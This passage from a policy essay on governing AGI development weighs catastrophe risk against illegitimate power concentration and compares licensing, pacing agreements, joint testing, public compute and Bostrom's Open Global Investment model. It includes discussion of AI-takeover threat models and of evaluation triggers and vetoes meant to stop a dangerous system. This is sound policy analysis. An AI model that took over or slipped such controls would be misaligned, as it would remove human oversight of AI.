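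Very pessimistic people may not follow this pattern. Someone who thinks disaster is 95% likely, because nobody knows how to align such systems, might expect a single project to remove only a fiftieth of the risk, or 1.9 percentage points, about the same as for the optimists. They will probably want to stop AGI development, whoever is doing it.

**How bad illegitimate power is.** Davidson (2025) argues in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that w could plausibly be more than 1, because he expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. He acknowledges that a takeover would suggest that efforts to align the AI had failed, but a person who seized power would probably also be worse than average. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the essay recalls that he and others had previously concluded that human takeover was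 probably the better of the two. In *Extreme power concentration*, the career advice group 80,000 Hours rates AI takeover as its top problem and extreme power concentration as among the most pressing. That ranking reflects more than how bad each outcome would be, so it does not settle the value of w.

Views of legitimacy also affect w. People who value legitimacy only for its results will give a low w to a comfortable dictatorship, while those who value it in itself will give a high w.

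Nobody knows the true size of the 4-point cut in catastrophe risk or the 6-point increase in the risk of entrenched power either, and Forethought's researchers say they have not modeled the tradeoff. If the cut could be anywhere from 3 to 5 points and the increase anywhere from 4 to 8, the break-even value of w could be anywhere from 0.38 to 1.25, a range that covers most of the disagreement about centralization.

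### Legitimacy as a minimum requirement

Some people would refuse to trade legitimacy for safety at any fixed rate. They could instead require every arrangement to meet a minimum standard of legitimacy, such as having a law that covers the power its leaders use and an outside body that can end the arrangement. They would then choose whichever of the remaining arrangements did the most for survival.

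This rules out the permanent single project, the secret pacing agreement and the merger by emergency order, however much safety they offer. It also makes w irrelevant. With the invented numbers above, everyone would choose the temporary merger, including people with a w of 1.2, who would have chosen licensing if they had weighed safety against legitimacy. A minimum can therefore lead to more centralization than weighing does, because legitimacy beyond the minimum doesn't count.

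The result depends on where the minimum is set. If people in other countries must have a vote, licensing and open competition both fail. A strict minimum could also require people to reject an arrangement that would cut the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, which few would accept. An exception for emergencies would solve this, but anyone trying to seize power would claim that there was an emergency. The exception would be much safer if a legislature wrote it in advance and an independent panel decided when it applied.

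### Arrangements that help or hinder each other

**Licensing and pacing.** If a pacing agreement's limits on capability growth became license conditions, a developer that broke them could lose its license, and every domestic newcomer would have to comply. The licensing authority could also require embedded evaluators instead of relying on each company's terms. But one office would then decide who may build frontier AI and how fast. Having a separate panel set the pace, with courts able to review both bodies' decisions, would be safer.

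**Joint testing and triggers.** Tests that competitors develop together could supply the indicator for a staged trigger, since every developer's models would take them. But jointly written tests may have the same flaws. In the earlier example, adding a second independent test raised the share of alarms that were real from 32% to 81%. If half of the false alarms came from a flaw common to both tests, that share would rise to only about 44%. Someone outside the group should therefore write at least one of the tests.

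**Public compute and licensing.** If license conditions stop developers from publishing the weights of frontier models, a public computing center could restore some of the lost access by letting researchers study and fine-tune the models on its machines without taking copies. This would only partly replace having their own copies, because they would still depend on the center.

Some combinations work badly. If public compute helps followers while a pacing agreement holds back the leaders, the race will be closer when the agreement ends. Adding arrangements can also reduce legitimacy. A government that licenses developers, supplies their chips and runs their tests could control every developer, even if each arrangement looks modest on its own.

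### Open Global Investment

Bostrom's Open Global Investment model is a package of this kind, built around who owns the developers. It has five elements.

1. One or more companies develop AGI, and people and governments around the world can buy their shares.
2. Legal and practical obstacles make it hard for any government to seize the companies.
3. The companies have stronger internal governance than is usual, such as boards that meet more often.
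4. The host government, probably the United States, sets rules for responsible development and may become a partner.
5. Countries add international agreements as far as these are desirable and feasible.

Bostrom calls the model basically the status quo and offers it for comparison with other options, without a high level of conviction. He is neutral on whether there should be one company or several. If a single company is better, the government could license only that company or force the others to merge with it.

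Bostrom argues that a national Manhattan Project would need massive public funding, appeal less to today's companies and exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. He compares inequality using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same share and close to 1 if one person has everything. Global stock ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92, while an American project scores about 0.96 even if every American has an equal stake. The gap is small, and the coefficient measures ownership better than influence here. A national project would give a vote to a poor American who owns no shares, but not to a Brazilian pension fund that would own shares in a company.

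He expects a project modeled on CERN to be slow and to have trouble keeping secrets, and says it would not stop others from competing. He prefers his model to one based on Intelsat because it uses existing property law, needs less government money, and gives wealthy and powerful people a personal reason to oppose a seizure. He concedes that a collaboration between governments might seem more legitimate, and that under his model the United States would collect most of the tax on the profits.

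*Open Global Investment Comparisons and Critique* rates power concentration as low even if there is only one company, and as medium under the status quo. Those ratings, which are partly judgments original to the page, seem to understate how much power a monopoly would concentrate, because whoever runs the company still decides what its AI does, even if a million shareholders divide its profits.

Anthropic went public in November 2026 in the biggest stock market listing on record (Arab News, *Anthropic surges in market debut after biggest IPO on record*, 2026). Small investors could take part in 15 countries, including the United States (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO country-wise broker list across markets*). Japan was the only one in Asia, and none was in Africa or Latin America, though investors elsewhere may be able to buy the shares now that they trade. Outsiders therefore have fairly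 open access to the profits but not to control, because the founders' company keeps its narrow majority of the general votes. After most of the founders have left, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, a structure once popular as a way to prevent hostile takeovers (The Standard, *Who controls powerful AI?*, 2026).

The promise not to seize companies looks less secure. By June 2026 both President Trump and Senator Sanders had expressed interest in public stakes in AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026). Altman floated a plan for leading AI companies to give 5% of their equity to an American sovereign fund, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). A 5% gift might fit Bostrom's model, since he wants public funds to own some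 of the shares, but he wants governments to renounce levies like the 50% one in Sanders's bill.

One reader of the proposal argued that foreign governments can no longer trust any American guarantee. Bostrom replied that international investors still want American assets, and that property law may be more reliable than other American commitments. That demand shows confidence in ordinary debts, but nobody has tested such a guarantee on a company that could shift the balance of military power. Another reader replied that he buys American assets without any faith in the country.

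Other readers objected that the model does nothing to stop an AI from taking over. Bostrom answered that every governance model has this problem, and that under his, either the company or the government can veto a dangerous system. A member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team disagreed that every model has the problem, saying that the institute's plan for an international halt would prevent such a system from being built. Bostrom accepts that his model is the wrong choice for people who want to stop AGI entirely. The two vetoes may also be less independent than they look. Bostrom expects very fast progress to require close, continuous contact between the company and the government, which would make it harder for either to refuse the other.

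The most serious criticism is that a temporary model could become permanent. Bostrom means it to cover the period before full superintelligence. One critic argued that the most valuable company in history could block any later change, and that wealth is an arbitrary way to choose who holds such power. Another critic, Wei Dai, objected that the model rewards founders and early investors for increasing the risk of extinction. Bostrom prefers moral blame to retroactive financial punishment, though he would accept higher taxes well short of 100%.

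The model therefore mainly addresses who should own AGI developers. Most of its effect on survival depends on the rules in its fourth element, which Bostrom leaves largely open. Licensing, pacing limits and independent tests could fill that gap. His second element conflicts with a temporary merger, because anything that protects a company from seizure also makes an emergency takeover harder. A statute could reconcile them by banning confiscation but allowing temporary, compensated control of frontier training, as the railroad law did for railroads.

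### Which steps are hard to undo

Splitting up a merged project would be difficult, but handing over model weights is harder to reverse, and publishing them is practically irreversible. Some of Bostrom's safeguards are also meant to be hard to undo. In one version, data centers would run only while enough countries kept sending them coded messages, and the United States could not easily take this control back.

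Waiting can be irreversible too. If one developer pulls far ahead while Congress debates, the government may lose the chance to license it. Preparation should therefore come early, while steps that are hard to reverse should wait for strong evidence. A sensible order would be:

1. **Now:** companies share incident reports, admit embedded evaluators with full access and develop common tests. They can stop at any time.
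2. **Next, before AI does most of its own research:** Congress creates licenses that cover training and internal use, with power to halt dangerous runs and limits on pace that expire unless renewed. Public compute for safety research can grow alongside.
3. **In the same law:** Congress defines the trigger for a temporary merger, the panel that judges it, the compensation and the end date. Writing this down commits nobody to using it.
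4. **After an alarm:** the panel pauses the most dangerous work, and repeats the tests before any developer shares methods or staff.
5. **Only if a pause fails or cannot last:** the government takes temporary control of frontier training.

A permanent single project does not belong on this list because Congress might not be able to abolish one that proved dangerous. If temporary control proved inadequate, Congress could still create a permanent project later.
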